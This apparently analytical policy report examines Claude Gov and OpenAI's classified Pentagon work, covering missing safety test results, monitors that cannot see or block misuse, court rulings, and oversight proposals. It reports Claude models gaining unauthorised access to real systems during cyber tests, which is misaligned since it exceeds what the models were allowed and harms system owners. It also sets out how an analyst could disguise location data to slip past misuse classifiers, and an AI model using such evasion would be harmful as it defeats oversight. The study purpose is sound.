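Anthropic says that its Claude Gov models "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". This is some reassurance, since Anthropic tests its models more than most developers do, but it has published no results for Claude Gov. If the tests measure how often Claude refuses military requests, a model built to refuse fewer of them should have scored differently, and Anthropic has not said which differences it accepted.

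A convincing result would compare Claude Gov with the commercial model it came from, on the same prompts.

| Prompts | Result if the change stayed narrow |
|---|---|
| Requests that the government terms permit | Refusals fall |
| Similar requests that the terms forbid, such as mass surveillance of Americans | Refusals stay the same |
| Dangerous requests on unrelated subjects | Refusals stay the same |
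| Ordinary questions that give the model a chance to deceive, flatter or mislead | Behaviour stays the same |
| The last three groups again, laid out like classified documents | No difference from the plain versions |

Researchers have already built much of what is needed to test whether relaxing refusals changes more than intended. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a national security benchmark, pairs each of its 1,235 harmful prompts with a harmless one with similar keywords, so a tester can see whether a model still tells them apart. Domingues and colleagues provide a way to compare behaviour before and after training. They also found that the usual eight questions can miss a change entirely. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on those questions, while their discrimination score rose by 0.18.

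A test for unintended changes would need to be large. Suppose the commercial model answers 2% of dangerous requests and the government version answers 4%. The rate of harmful answers has doubled, but a tester would need about 1,100 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

Secrecy is a poor reason to withhold most of these results. Publishing how Claude Gov responds to questions about nerve agents or fraud would reveal nothing about how an intelligence agency uses it. The prompts modelled on classified work could stay unpublished and still be open to inspection. EdgeRunner, for example, keeps its tests of military tasks secret but lets any US service member or civil servant ask to audit them.

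## Whether anyone can see and stop misuse on a classified network

Anthropic has told two courts that once its model is on a classified network, it can't see or stop the government using the model for something the contract forbids.

### What Anthropic can see

The fullest public description of Claude Gov's monitoring is in Judge Rita Lin's August 2026 order in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California). Anthropic can't read the monitor's risk scores, and the order doesn't identify who, if anyone, does.

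The monitor can't block anything, and the usage policy is purely contractual. If an agency began using Claude Gov for mass surveillance of Americans, the model would keep working just as well, and Anthropic wouldn't know unless someone told it.

This lack of access helped Anthropic a great deal in court because it undercut Emil Michael's warning that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. At a March hearing, the government's lawyer, Eric Hamilton, said the worry was that Anthropic "will manipulate the software", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*.

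The government soon dropped the charge, which assumed that Anthropic could access the software. The Pentagon had ordered an audit of the Anthropic technology it already used, to look for malicious or accidental intrusions. Its lawyers never claimed that the audit had found any.

A company that can't access a system can neither sabotage it nor police its use. The evidence that cleared Anthropic in Lin's court therefore also means that the company's two red lines restrain the Pentagon only as far as the Pentagon, or a contractor working for it, chooses to honour them.

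The D.C. Circuit gave less weight to the absence of a "kill switch". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's answer that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority was right that Anthropic could train the next model to refuse more, or decline to supply one. But this is a very slow way to enforce a contract, and Anthropic would first have to find out that something had gone wrong.

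### OpenAI's claim that it can verify its red lines

OpenAI, by contrast, said in February that its own classified deal "will enable us to independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, and that it was confident mass surveillance of Americans with its models "cannot happen". It based this on the contract, existing law, its decision to supply the models only through the cloud, its own classifiers and its staff with security clearances.

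OpenAI can't monitor a classified cloud from an ordinary office as it monitors ChatGPT. Cleared employees would have to read the classifiers' results inside the classified network, and the agency would decide how much they could see. Having cleared employees do this is feasible, since Microsoft's cleared staff already operate a Secret-level cloud. But OpenAI's access depends on contract terms that the government has redacted or not released.

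When OpenAI told the public that it would be able to verify its red lines, it had not finished negotiating with the Pentagon over how to do so. On 4 March Connie LaRossa, who leads the company's US national security policy, said that the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. The two sides had given themselves three months to settle open questions, including the technical safety mechanisms.

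The Pentagon's position is odd too, because if OpenAI's classifiers can block a request during an operation, OpenAI has much of the power that Michael accused Anthropic of having. On 27 February the Pentagon moved to blacklist Anthropic, which could not interrupt its model, and reached a deal with OpenAI, which intended to keep running software around its own. Perhaps the Pentagon trusted OpenAI because the company had accepted the "all lawful purposes" clause. Or perhaps the classifiers only record what they find, a possibility OpenAI's announcement leaves open. In that case they would be more like Claude Gov's monitor than OpenAI implied, with the important difference that OpenAI could read the results.

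### Amodei's objection

Dario Amodei criticized OpenAI's safeguards the same day in a memo to Anthropic's staff, which The Information published on 4 March. He wrote that in military use such measures were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater", The Decoder reports.

Amodei's reason was that a model has only the information someone gives it. A request to rank ten targets looks the same whether an officer will study the answer or a program will pass it straight to a weapon. The model also can't determine whether the records it is analysing belong to Americans or foreigners, or whether the people in them consented. Amodei wrote that getting around a refusal is often "as easy as just misinforming the model about the data it is analyzing".

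The memo also insulted OpenAI's employees, calling them "sort of a gullible bunch", and accused Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, of deceiving people about the deal. On 5 March Amodei apologised "for the tone", saying he had written the memo within hours of a chaotic series of announcements and that it did not reflect "careful or considered views" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'*).

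It's unclear how much of the memo this took back. Either way, the 20% deserves little weight, because Amodei offered it as a "general sense" and was writing about a competitor that had just taken Anthropic's place. The argument about what information is available to a model doesn't depend on that figure or on Amodei's mood when he wrote the memo. It also applies to Claude Gov, whose monitor receives the same prompts and can't block them.

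The argument is about software, but a cleared employee who sees a suspicious request can ask where the records came from and who will act on the answer.

### Merging purchased location records

Suppose an analyst has two files bought from data brokers. One lists where millions of phones were at different times, with a device number for each phone. The other matches device numbers to home addresses. The analyst asks a model to merge the files into a timeline of every household's movements.

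As Nolan notes, the US government has often maintained that it is legal to buy and analyse such data in bulk. But if the phones belong to Americans, the request would violate both Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance and the terms on purchased data that OpenAI added in March.

Claude Gov might refuse, although Anthropic built it to refuse less. If it complied, the monitor would record a score that Anthropic could not read, and the analyst would have the timelines.

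OpenAI's classifiers would have a better chance of detecting misuse than Amodei's argument suggests, because phone location records show which country they come from. A classifier could flag a file full of street addresses in Ohio, but it could not determine whether the agency had bought the file or obtained it with a warrant, or whether the phones belonged to soldiers who had agreed to a security check.

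An analyst could hide from the model which country the phone data came from in a minute. Adding 120 degrees to every longitude moves Columbus, Ohio, to within about 25 kilometres of Sivas in Turkey and leaves the distances between the phones unchanged. Subtracting eight hours from every timestamp makes the owners still appear to sleep at night, local time. The analyst could also remove the addresses, then undo all these changes once the model had finished.

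An even simpler way around the safeguards is to show the model no records. The analyst could ask it to write a program that joins two tables by device number and sorts the result by time. A delivery company might ask for the same program to track its vans, so no sensible classifier would block the request. The analyst could then run the program on a million households without the model.

False alarms are a problem even when nobody is hiding anything, because the military constantly combines location data to follow ships, convoys and its own equipment. As an invented example, suppose analysts make 100,000 such requests, of which the contract forbids 100. A classifier that catches 90% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 5% of the others would raise 5,085 alarms, of which 90 would be real. Cleared staff would have to investigate about 57 alarms for every breach they found, and in most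 cases they would need the agency to tell them truthfully where the data came from.

If it works as described, OpenAI's arrangement therefore protects better than Anthropic's against a careless analyst or one acting alone, because the agency has every reason to help catch them. It is much weaker against a programme that the agency's leaders have approved and want to conceal, so "cannot happen" is far too strong a claim.

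The contract still has some value. Amodei also claimed in his memo that, near the end of the talks, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data", according to The Decoder. Anthropic refused because the phrase covered the use that worried it most. This is one side's account, from a memo that Amodei has partly disowned. If it is accurate, the Pentagon cared about a limit that Anthropic could not enforce, presumably because it expected its own lawyers to take the words seriously.

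### Who else could notice

Because the developer sees little or nothing, detection falls mostly to people in or near the government.

| Who | What they could see | What they could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's supervisors | Prompts, answers and risk scores, if the agency keeps them and someone reads them | Stop the work and discipline the user | They may have ordered it |
| The Pentagon's inspector general | Records and witnesses, on request | Investigate and report to Congress | Needs a reason to look in the right place |
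| Congressional committees | What the department tells them or they compel it to produce | Hold hearings, cut funds, change the law | Depend on the department for most of their information |
| Contractors that run the platform | Possibly the logs, depending on their contract | Raise the matter with the agency or an inspector | The agency is their customer |

The National Security Agency's record suggests that reviewing logs matters more for catching misuse than keeping them. In 2013 its inspector general described to Senator Charles Grassley twelve cases since 2003 in which people had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems. One person searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on the first day of having access, and a review of the logs uncovered it four days later. Another spied on the phones of several foreign women for about five years and was discovered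 only after one of the women told a government employee of her suspicions.

All twelve were individuals acting for themselves. Inspectors have a harder job when superiors order the misuse. By law, the defense secretary can halt an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general that involves operational plans or intelligence if the secretary judges this necessary for national security, but must then give Congress the reasons.

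An inspector also needs a rule to check the agency against. If a contract allows "any lawful use" with no further limits, merging purchased location records may not break any rule. Under OpenAI's March terms, the Pentagon has promised not to do this deliberately to Americans, so an inspector who found such a programme could at least report a breach of contract. A written limit can therefore be useful even if the vendor never sees a prompt.

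Contractors are probably the outsiders best placed to see misuse. Palantir, which runs the Maven Smart System, may see far more of what users do than a model's developer can, but it is unclear whether it would act on what it saw. In the memo, Amodei wrote that Palantir had offered both Anthropic and OpenAI a classifier that would supposedly block certain uses, and he suspected that the aim was to placate unhappy employees. His account is hostile, and a person familiar with OpenAI's plans told The Information that OpenAI was not working with Palantir on defence. By September, though, people were using ChatGPT inside Maven, so what OpenAI can verify there may depend partly on what Palantir's platform records.

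### The question about an operation

A developer that asks about a use of its model can cause a dispute, as happened when an Anthropic executive questioned a Pentagon software supplier. Bot Mutiny cites press reports, which Anthropic put into the court record, that identify the supplier as Palantir and the operation as the one that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, but Michael wrote that it "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working".

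Michael maintained that the contract clearly permitted the use, and Anthropic did not object to it, so this is not a documented case of misuse. No Anthropic monitoring system revealed the operation. Anthropic's only monitoring on these networks is word of mouth, so the executive must have heard or read about it.

In the memorandum that justified the designation, Michael presented Anthropic's question as the last thing to compound the company's "hostile posture". Lin thought this was absurd and wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary "whenever it asks probing questions". But the D.C. Circuit majority counted the dispute against Anthropic. A developer that hears a worrying rumour about its model therefore has a strong commercial reason to keep quiet.

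### Oversight without a veto

The Pentagon objects to a private company stopping an operation. It has less reason to object to an independent person checking afterwards what a model did, so some proposals call for this kind of review.

The most detailed is *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, by a former Google DeepMind researcher who designed it with Google in mind. The framework bans targeting without meaningful human control and the profiling of people who aren't already under individual investigation. The profiling rule expressly covers purchased location data. It also requires a judge's approval for each person in the United States and for each US citizen or permanent resident anywhere, so the request to merge millions of phone records would fail.

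The framework then matches the uses of a model to what the developer can see:

| Tier | Where the model runs | What the company keeps | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's own cloud | Monitoring, classifiers and the ability to suspend service | All, including targeting and the analysis of individuals, within the two bans |
| 2 | The customer's site, with a permanent connection to the company | The same | The same |
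| 3 | A network cut off from the company | Only the choice of model and a licence that expires after 12 months | Work such as translation, logistics and maintenance |

At Tier 3, a company would supply only a model built for a single task, and would remove its other abilities so thoroughly that restoring them would not be worthwhile. Claude Gov would not qualify, because it is a general-purpose model that analyses intelligence on a network where Anthropic can monitor nothing. Agencies would have to let the developer monitor their use or give up much of what they wanted the model for.

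Seven senior employees would review the contracts. They could not block one, but a yearly report to the company's AI staff would list the number of times its leaders had overruled them. Two or three of the seven would hold top-secret clearances and give the others an unclassified summary of what they had seen. If the others doubted the summary, they could vote to get a second opinion from another cleared person, possibly from outside the company. If a customer insisted on "all lawful use", the company would ask to see the government's legal reasoning, and a neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would check compliance.

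The reviewers cannot veto contracts, but the company must be able to suspend service within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, a power the Pentagon would surely call a veto. The company's chief executive and chief scientist would decide whether to use it, and could restrict only some functions if a full suspension would endanger people. The framework acknowledges that suspending a model during a military operation would meet resistance, and the events of 2026 suggest that the resistance would be strong. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the supply-chain law, the ability to suspend service might also count against the company.

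A more modest scheme could keep the neutral auditor and drop the power to suspend. Claude Gov's monitor already records a score for each prompt. The Pentagon could store the prompts and scores where the users' commanders can't edit them, and let a cleared reviewer from outside the chain of command read a random sample. The reviewer would report breaches to the inspector general and the relevant committees, but tell the developer only the number of breaches. The developer could consider that number when deciding whether to renew the contract, and nobody outside the government could interrupt an operation.

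Sampling is much better at catching a large programme of misuse than a single misuse. If the reviewer reads one prompt in every 1,000, a lone forbidden request has a 0.1% chance of appearing in the sample, while a surveillance programme that needs 5,000 prompts has a 99.3% chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). The reviewer would still need access to the record of where the data came from to recognise the prompt as a breach. An agency that used the model once to write data-merging software, then ran it elsewhere, would leave only one prompt to find.

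Someone would have to decide who reads the logs. OpenAI said in March that the Pentagon planned a working group of AI developers, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff. That group could make the decision, although OpenAI described it only as a forum for dialogue.

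## Whether the models were tested for what they may now do

A developer that can't monitor its model on a classified network has to rely mostly on tests run beforehand. So does anyone outside the government who wants to know whether the model is safe. Anthropic has published a short assessment of one version of Claude Gov. The Pentagon also tests models before it uses them, but its results are not public.

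### Tests for danger and tests for reliability

Developers mostly publish tests of whether a model is dangerous in general, for example whether it could help someone make a nerve agent or would sabotage the organisation using it. An agency also needs to know how often the model gets a particular job right.

A score that raises concern on a danger test can be welcome on a test of usefulness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, gives a score of 0.613 on a set of AI research tasks for Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic had decided that only a score below 0.6 would rule out the possibility that a model matched an entry-level researcher, so it treated the result as a possible warning. A customer who wanted help with research would have welcomed the same score. Passing a danger test also doesn't make a model accurate, since a model with no inclination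 to deceive anyone can still get the location of a bridge wrong.

Anthropic publishes a system card describing its tests of each model it releases. Since February it has also published risk reports that cover all its models together. The first covered four dangers: sabotage by a model, automated research, the production of known chemical or biological weapons, and the production of novel ones. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists three threat models in the August edition: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

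In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi finds it odd that the August edition leaves cyber risks out of its core threat models, and notes that its misalignment scenario excludes "honest mistakes". Anthropic has reasons for both choices, because the reports are about catastrophes. But the Pentagon's terms allowed offensive cyber operations, and intelligence analysts have most reason to worry about honest mistakes.

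Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes other tests for risks, including in-depth testing with outside experts on subjects covered by the usage policy and evaluations by the British and American government institutes. Testing whether Claude resists what the general policy forbids is of limited help to a customer whose contract permits some of it.

### Anthropic's assessment of Claude Gov

When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said the models had been through the same safety testing as its other models, but gave no results. The February risk report includes some. By then, the main Claude Gov model was a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic had lightly fine-tuned to refuse less in classified settings. Anthropic tested it with an automated behavioural audit, in which a version of Claude Opus 4.5 with reduced refusals tried to draw bad behaviour out of it in simulated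 conversations.

Claude Gov cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would ordinarily count as misuse. The training was meant to do this, but in some cases the change went "beyond the behaviors we intended to reduce refusals for". Anthropic thinks the habit of refusing less may have generalised. This is the best public evidence on whether relaxing refusals in a real government model has effects its developer didn't intend, and it suggests that there are such effects. It is impossible to say how large they are, because Anthropic gives no rates, doesn't name the tasks, and removed some of the passage to protect its intellectual property.

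The other findings are more reassuring. Measures of deception and sabotage showed little or no change, so they give no evidence that training a model to refuse less makes it act against its users. Several character traits got slightly worse but stayed within the range of earlier Claude models. Claude Gov also mentioned less often that it might be in a test. Anthropic doesn't take this to mean that it noticed less often, because models tend to mention testing when they refuse, and Claude Gov refuses less.

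Anthropic concluded that it had no specific concern about sabotage by these models. This is narrower than concluding that the models are safe, and Anthropic acknowledges that their extra cooperation may matter for misuse.

Anthropic ran a similar audit on a research version of Opus that refuses almost nothing, and found that it made things up slightly more often, mainly when its tools or data were missing or broken. The published audit summary for Claude Gov also omits whether it had this fault, which an analyst would want to know because classified work presumably involves plenty of incomplete data.

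An appendix to the report lists the alignment of the other Claude Gov versions as "unknown" and their capabilities as "presumably similar" to those of the models they came from. "Unknown" is hard to reconcile with the assurance of June 2025. Perhaps the usual testing covered dangerous knowledge but not alignment, or Anthropic tested the ordinary models and assumed that the government versions would behave alike. The report warns against that assumption because small amounts of fine-tuning can significantly affect alignment. According to the report, nearly every widely deployed new model will probably need a fresh audit, except after very small adjustments. The changes made to the older versions may or may not have been that small.

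Even in a full audit, realistic testing would have been difficult. Anthropic acknowledges that its "limited visibility into government use" makes such testing harder. The company was writing about backdoors, hidden behaviours that an adversary plants in a model to trigger later, but limited visibility also makes it harder to test for ordinary errors.

### Testing by the Pentagon and its cloud providers

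According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it is undisputed that cloud providers and the Pentagon evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. They give the model prompts that mimic real applications and compare its behaviour with baseline models and human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests, and only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

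This sounds like roughly the right design, because comparing a model with people would show whether it does better than the analysts it is supposed to help, which a test for nerve agents can't show. But the description comes from Anthropic, which doesn't run the tests, and it doesn't include a list of tasks, error rates or a pass mark.

The lawsuit offers a little indirect evidence. The government was trying to show that nobody could trust Claude, so its lawyers had every reason to mention any poor results in these evaluations. The administrative record, the file of documents the government relied on, doesn't discuss the government's ability to test the models at all. Anthropic also told the court that, apart from the dispute over usage limits, government customers had only ever given it positive feedback on Claude's performance. I would count both facts in Claude's favour, but only slightly,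 because customers complain about the mistakes they notice, and the omission from the record might equally mean that the tests weren't thorough.

The Department of War's January memorandum lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" for officials to eliminate. Hegseth described such barriers as "operational risks" and said that "we are blowing up these barriers", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The memorandum does order one set of benchmarks for "objectivity", due within 90 days, as a primary criterion for buying models. These benchmarks are meant to measure freedom from ideological tuning, not accuracy at military work.

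To find out what works, the memorandum calls for "continuous field experimentation", in which operators try new tools and report back within days. It ties future funding to how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. For software that drafts orders or summarises meetings, this is probably better than a laboratory test, because people notice a bad draft. It is much worse at catching mistakes that look right, because an analyst who accepts a wrong name from a fluent summary will report that the tool saved time.

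The search for Claude's replacement seems to have followed this approach. Early in March the Pentagon began testing which models 25 of its "power users" favoured, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). It makes sense to ask these users, because they know the work and a model they dislike will go unused. But their preferences depend on speed and style as well as accuracy.

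A test of accuracy need not have taken them much longer. Testers need about 2,300 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that is wrong 1% of the time from one that is wrong 2% of the time. If 25 people each checked 92 answers per model, at five minutes an answer, each would need about one working day per model, provided that somebody already knew the right answers. The Pentagon may have run a test like this without announcing it.

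Pressure to adopt new models quickly makes careful testing harder. In February, Claude Gov's main version was based on Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic had released four newer models by then. The Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new models is meant to end this kind of delay, which may be due partly to paperwork and partly to testing.

| Tester | Model | What the test measured | Public results |
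|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, by June 2025 | The first Claude Gov models | "Safety", as for other Claude models | None |
| Anthropic, by February 2026 | Claude Gov based on Sonnet 4.5 | Deception, sabotage, character, cooperation with misuse | A summary without figures |
| Cloud providers and the Pentagon | Each new Claude model | Security, and behaviour on prompts that mimic real work | None |
| Pentagon "power users", from March 2026 | Possible replacements for Claude | Which models users favour | None, apart from officials' remarks |

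### The uses Anthropic permitted

In its complaint, Anthropic says that it "has never tested Claude" for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans, and gives this as part of its reason for banning both uses. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Claude's training and testing showed it was unsafe for these uses. Both statements can be true if Anthropic was extrapolating from faults found in other tests.

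The argument is sound, and it applies beyond the two banned uses. By January 2026 the Pentagon's terms also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, and Amodei listed operational planning among agencies' existing uses of Claude. If a lack of testing is a reason to forbid a use, Anthropic should have had tests for these uses too. Neither its announcement of Claude Gov nor its published audit describes any.

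Anthropic could answer that it objected to uses that remove people from the decision. A staff officer can discard a bad plan from Claude, but nobody can recall a launched missile. That is a good reason to demand less evidence for planning than for autonomous weapons, but not to demand none, especially since the officer needs to know which parts of the plan to check.

Anthropic's description of its models suggests that an agency would have a lot to check. The risk report calls Opus 4.6 highly capable but "not fully reliable" at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours, and reliable at a much smaller set of generally simpler tasks. Planning an operation is surely one of the harder tasks, and that month's Claude Gov came from a less capable model than Opus 4.6. Current models are much better, but an agency would still need to find out which of its tasks they can do reliably.

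A model used for offensive cyber operations has to reliably get into the right computer and stay out of others. Tests of hacking skill mostly measure whether it can get in. Anthropic accidentally learned something about whether models stay out of other computers when models undergoing cyber evaluations turned out to have internet access that thezvi describes as unintended.

Anthropic reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's real systems on four occasions. The company found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6, was in a set of transcripts that the search missed. Anthropic discovered it in August, seven months after it happened.

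Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000, but many of those runs may have given the model no occasion to look outside its test. The rate could be much higher in a real operation, where the target sits among thousands of machines that belong to somebody else. An agency would want to know that rate before it let a model work unattended. The episode also shows that even a tester with full access to the transcripts can easily miss this kind of error, and Anthropic has no transcripts to search on a classified network.

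### Models in simulated crises

The better-known public experiments on military judgement are war games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The models ran eight imaginary countries and chose among actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model launched nuclear weapons.

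Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

These alarming results bear only loosely on the government versions. The models were commercial ones playing national leaders in a game, where nobody dies and a bold move may simply look like good play. Payne's percentage also depends as much on his scenarios as on the models. Neither study is relevant to a logistics officer who wants fuel moved to a convoy. They matter more to an agency that asks a model how an adversary will react to a strike, because a model that predicts escalation may lead the agency to expect it too. An agency could test such predictions by giving the models past crises that can't have been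 in their training data and counting how often they correctly predict what the other side did. Agencies have files on such crises, so the government is much better placed to run this test than Anthropic or a university.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's announcement of its classified agreement is mostly about preventing forbidden uses. OpenAI says it had earlier held back from classified work because it "did not feel that our safeguards and systems were ready", but by February it evidently thought they were. The announcement gives neither the evidence for this change nor results for any military or intelligence task.

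Under the contract clause OpenAI published, the Pentagon must put AI through "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" in realistic conditions before deploying it in fully or partly autonomous systems. The clause attributes this duty to the Pentagon's own directive, and the published wording doesn't entitle OpenAI to see the results. OpenAI's engineers with security clearances might still see them if they are working alongside the people who run the tests.

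OpenAI has published figures for GPT-5.6-Cyber, its model for vetted defenders, but they measure how often the model complied with requests, not how often its help worked. Press reports on Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon cover what the Pentagon may do with Gemini and who controls the filters, but describe no tests of Gemini on the work it will do.

### Use in Venezuela and Iran

Real operations could supply the missing evidence. In its complaint, Anthropic cites reports that the Pentagon was still using Claude in its most important missions, which suggests that the people running those missions found it useful. Press reports link Claude to the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, but its contribution is not public.

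More is known about Iran. Kane and Chaudhry report that the military used Claude to generate and rank about 1,000 targets on the first day of the campaign there. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, expected to need more than a month even to begin moving away from Anthropic products embedded in operations tied to the conflict, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in JBizNews' *Pentagon Tests Rival AI Models In Race To Replace Anthropic*. The Star notes that the full extent of Claude's use in targeting isn't public.

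The figure of a thousand targets a day measures speed, not accuracy. To measure accuracy, someone would have to check how many targets on the list the model had identified correctly, how many of its mistakes a person caught, and how well the same staff would have done without it. At a hypothetical error rate of 1%, the list would contain ten mistakes. The Pentagon may have done this review. It would be the most valuable test of a government version so far, and the public would learn more from even a summary without locations than from all the published safety testing.

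The campaign also undermines part of Anthropic's assessment. In its February risk report, Anthropic judged the danger of sabotage in governments partly on the expectation that they would use Claude in limited ways. It also assumed that no major government relied on Claude so heavily that the model could strongly influence high-stakes decisions, and said that credible evidence to the contrary would cast doubt on its conclusions. Using Claude to rank bombing targets looks like such evidence, though much depends on how carefully officers reviewed the list. In August Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and reclassified February's rating to match, according to thezvi, who says the company cited the recent cyber incidents.

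### Which testing rules apply

Few public rules require anyone to test a model for these uses. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act may still require a commercial model sold in Europe to be evaluated for risks to the public, but the results would provide little information about a retrained version on an American classified network.

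In the United States, the White House's April 2025 memorandum on federal use of AI requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems before using them, but it exempts national security systems. According to the district court, these include systems for intelligence activities, for the command and control of forces, and for equipment that is integral to a weapon. The exemption therefore covers most of what Claude Gov was for. The Biden administration's 2024 framework for national security agencies called for realistic testing of high-impact uses, though an agency's chief AI officer could waive the testing. In Congress, committee versions of the 2026 defence bill called for teams to oversee and assess the Pentagon's AI models, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

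The strictest rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It would cover a drone that used a language model to choose what to attack. It explicitly excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it doesn't cover offensive cyber operations. Software that recommends targets to an officer is covered if it is part of a weapon system, but a planning tool used at headquarters probably isn't.

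The directive is also only a policy, so the board that can waive the Pentagon's non-statutory testing requirements could presumably waive it too. Nothing in the Department of War's January memorandum exempts the directive from such waivers. OpenAI's contract may be harder to get around, because it cites the version of the directive from a specific date, and waiving a policy doesn't amend a contract. If the Pentagon skipped the tests and OpenAI found out, the company could argue that the Pentagon had breached the contract.
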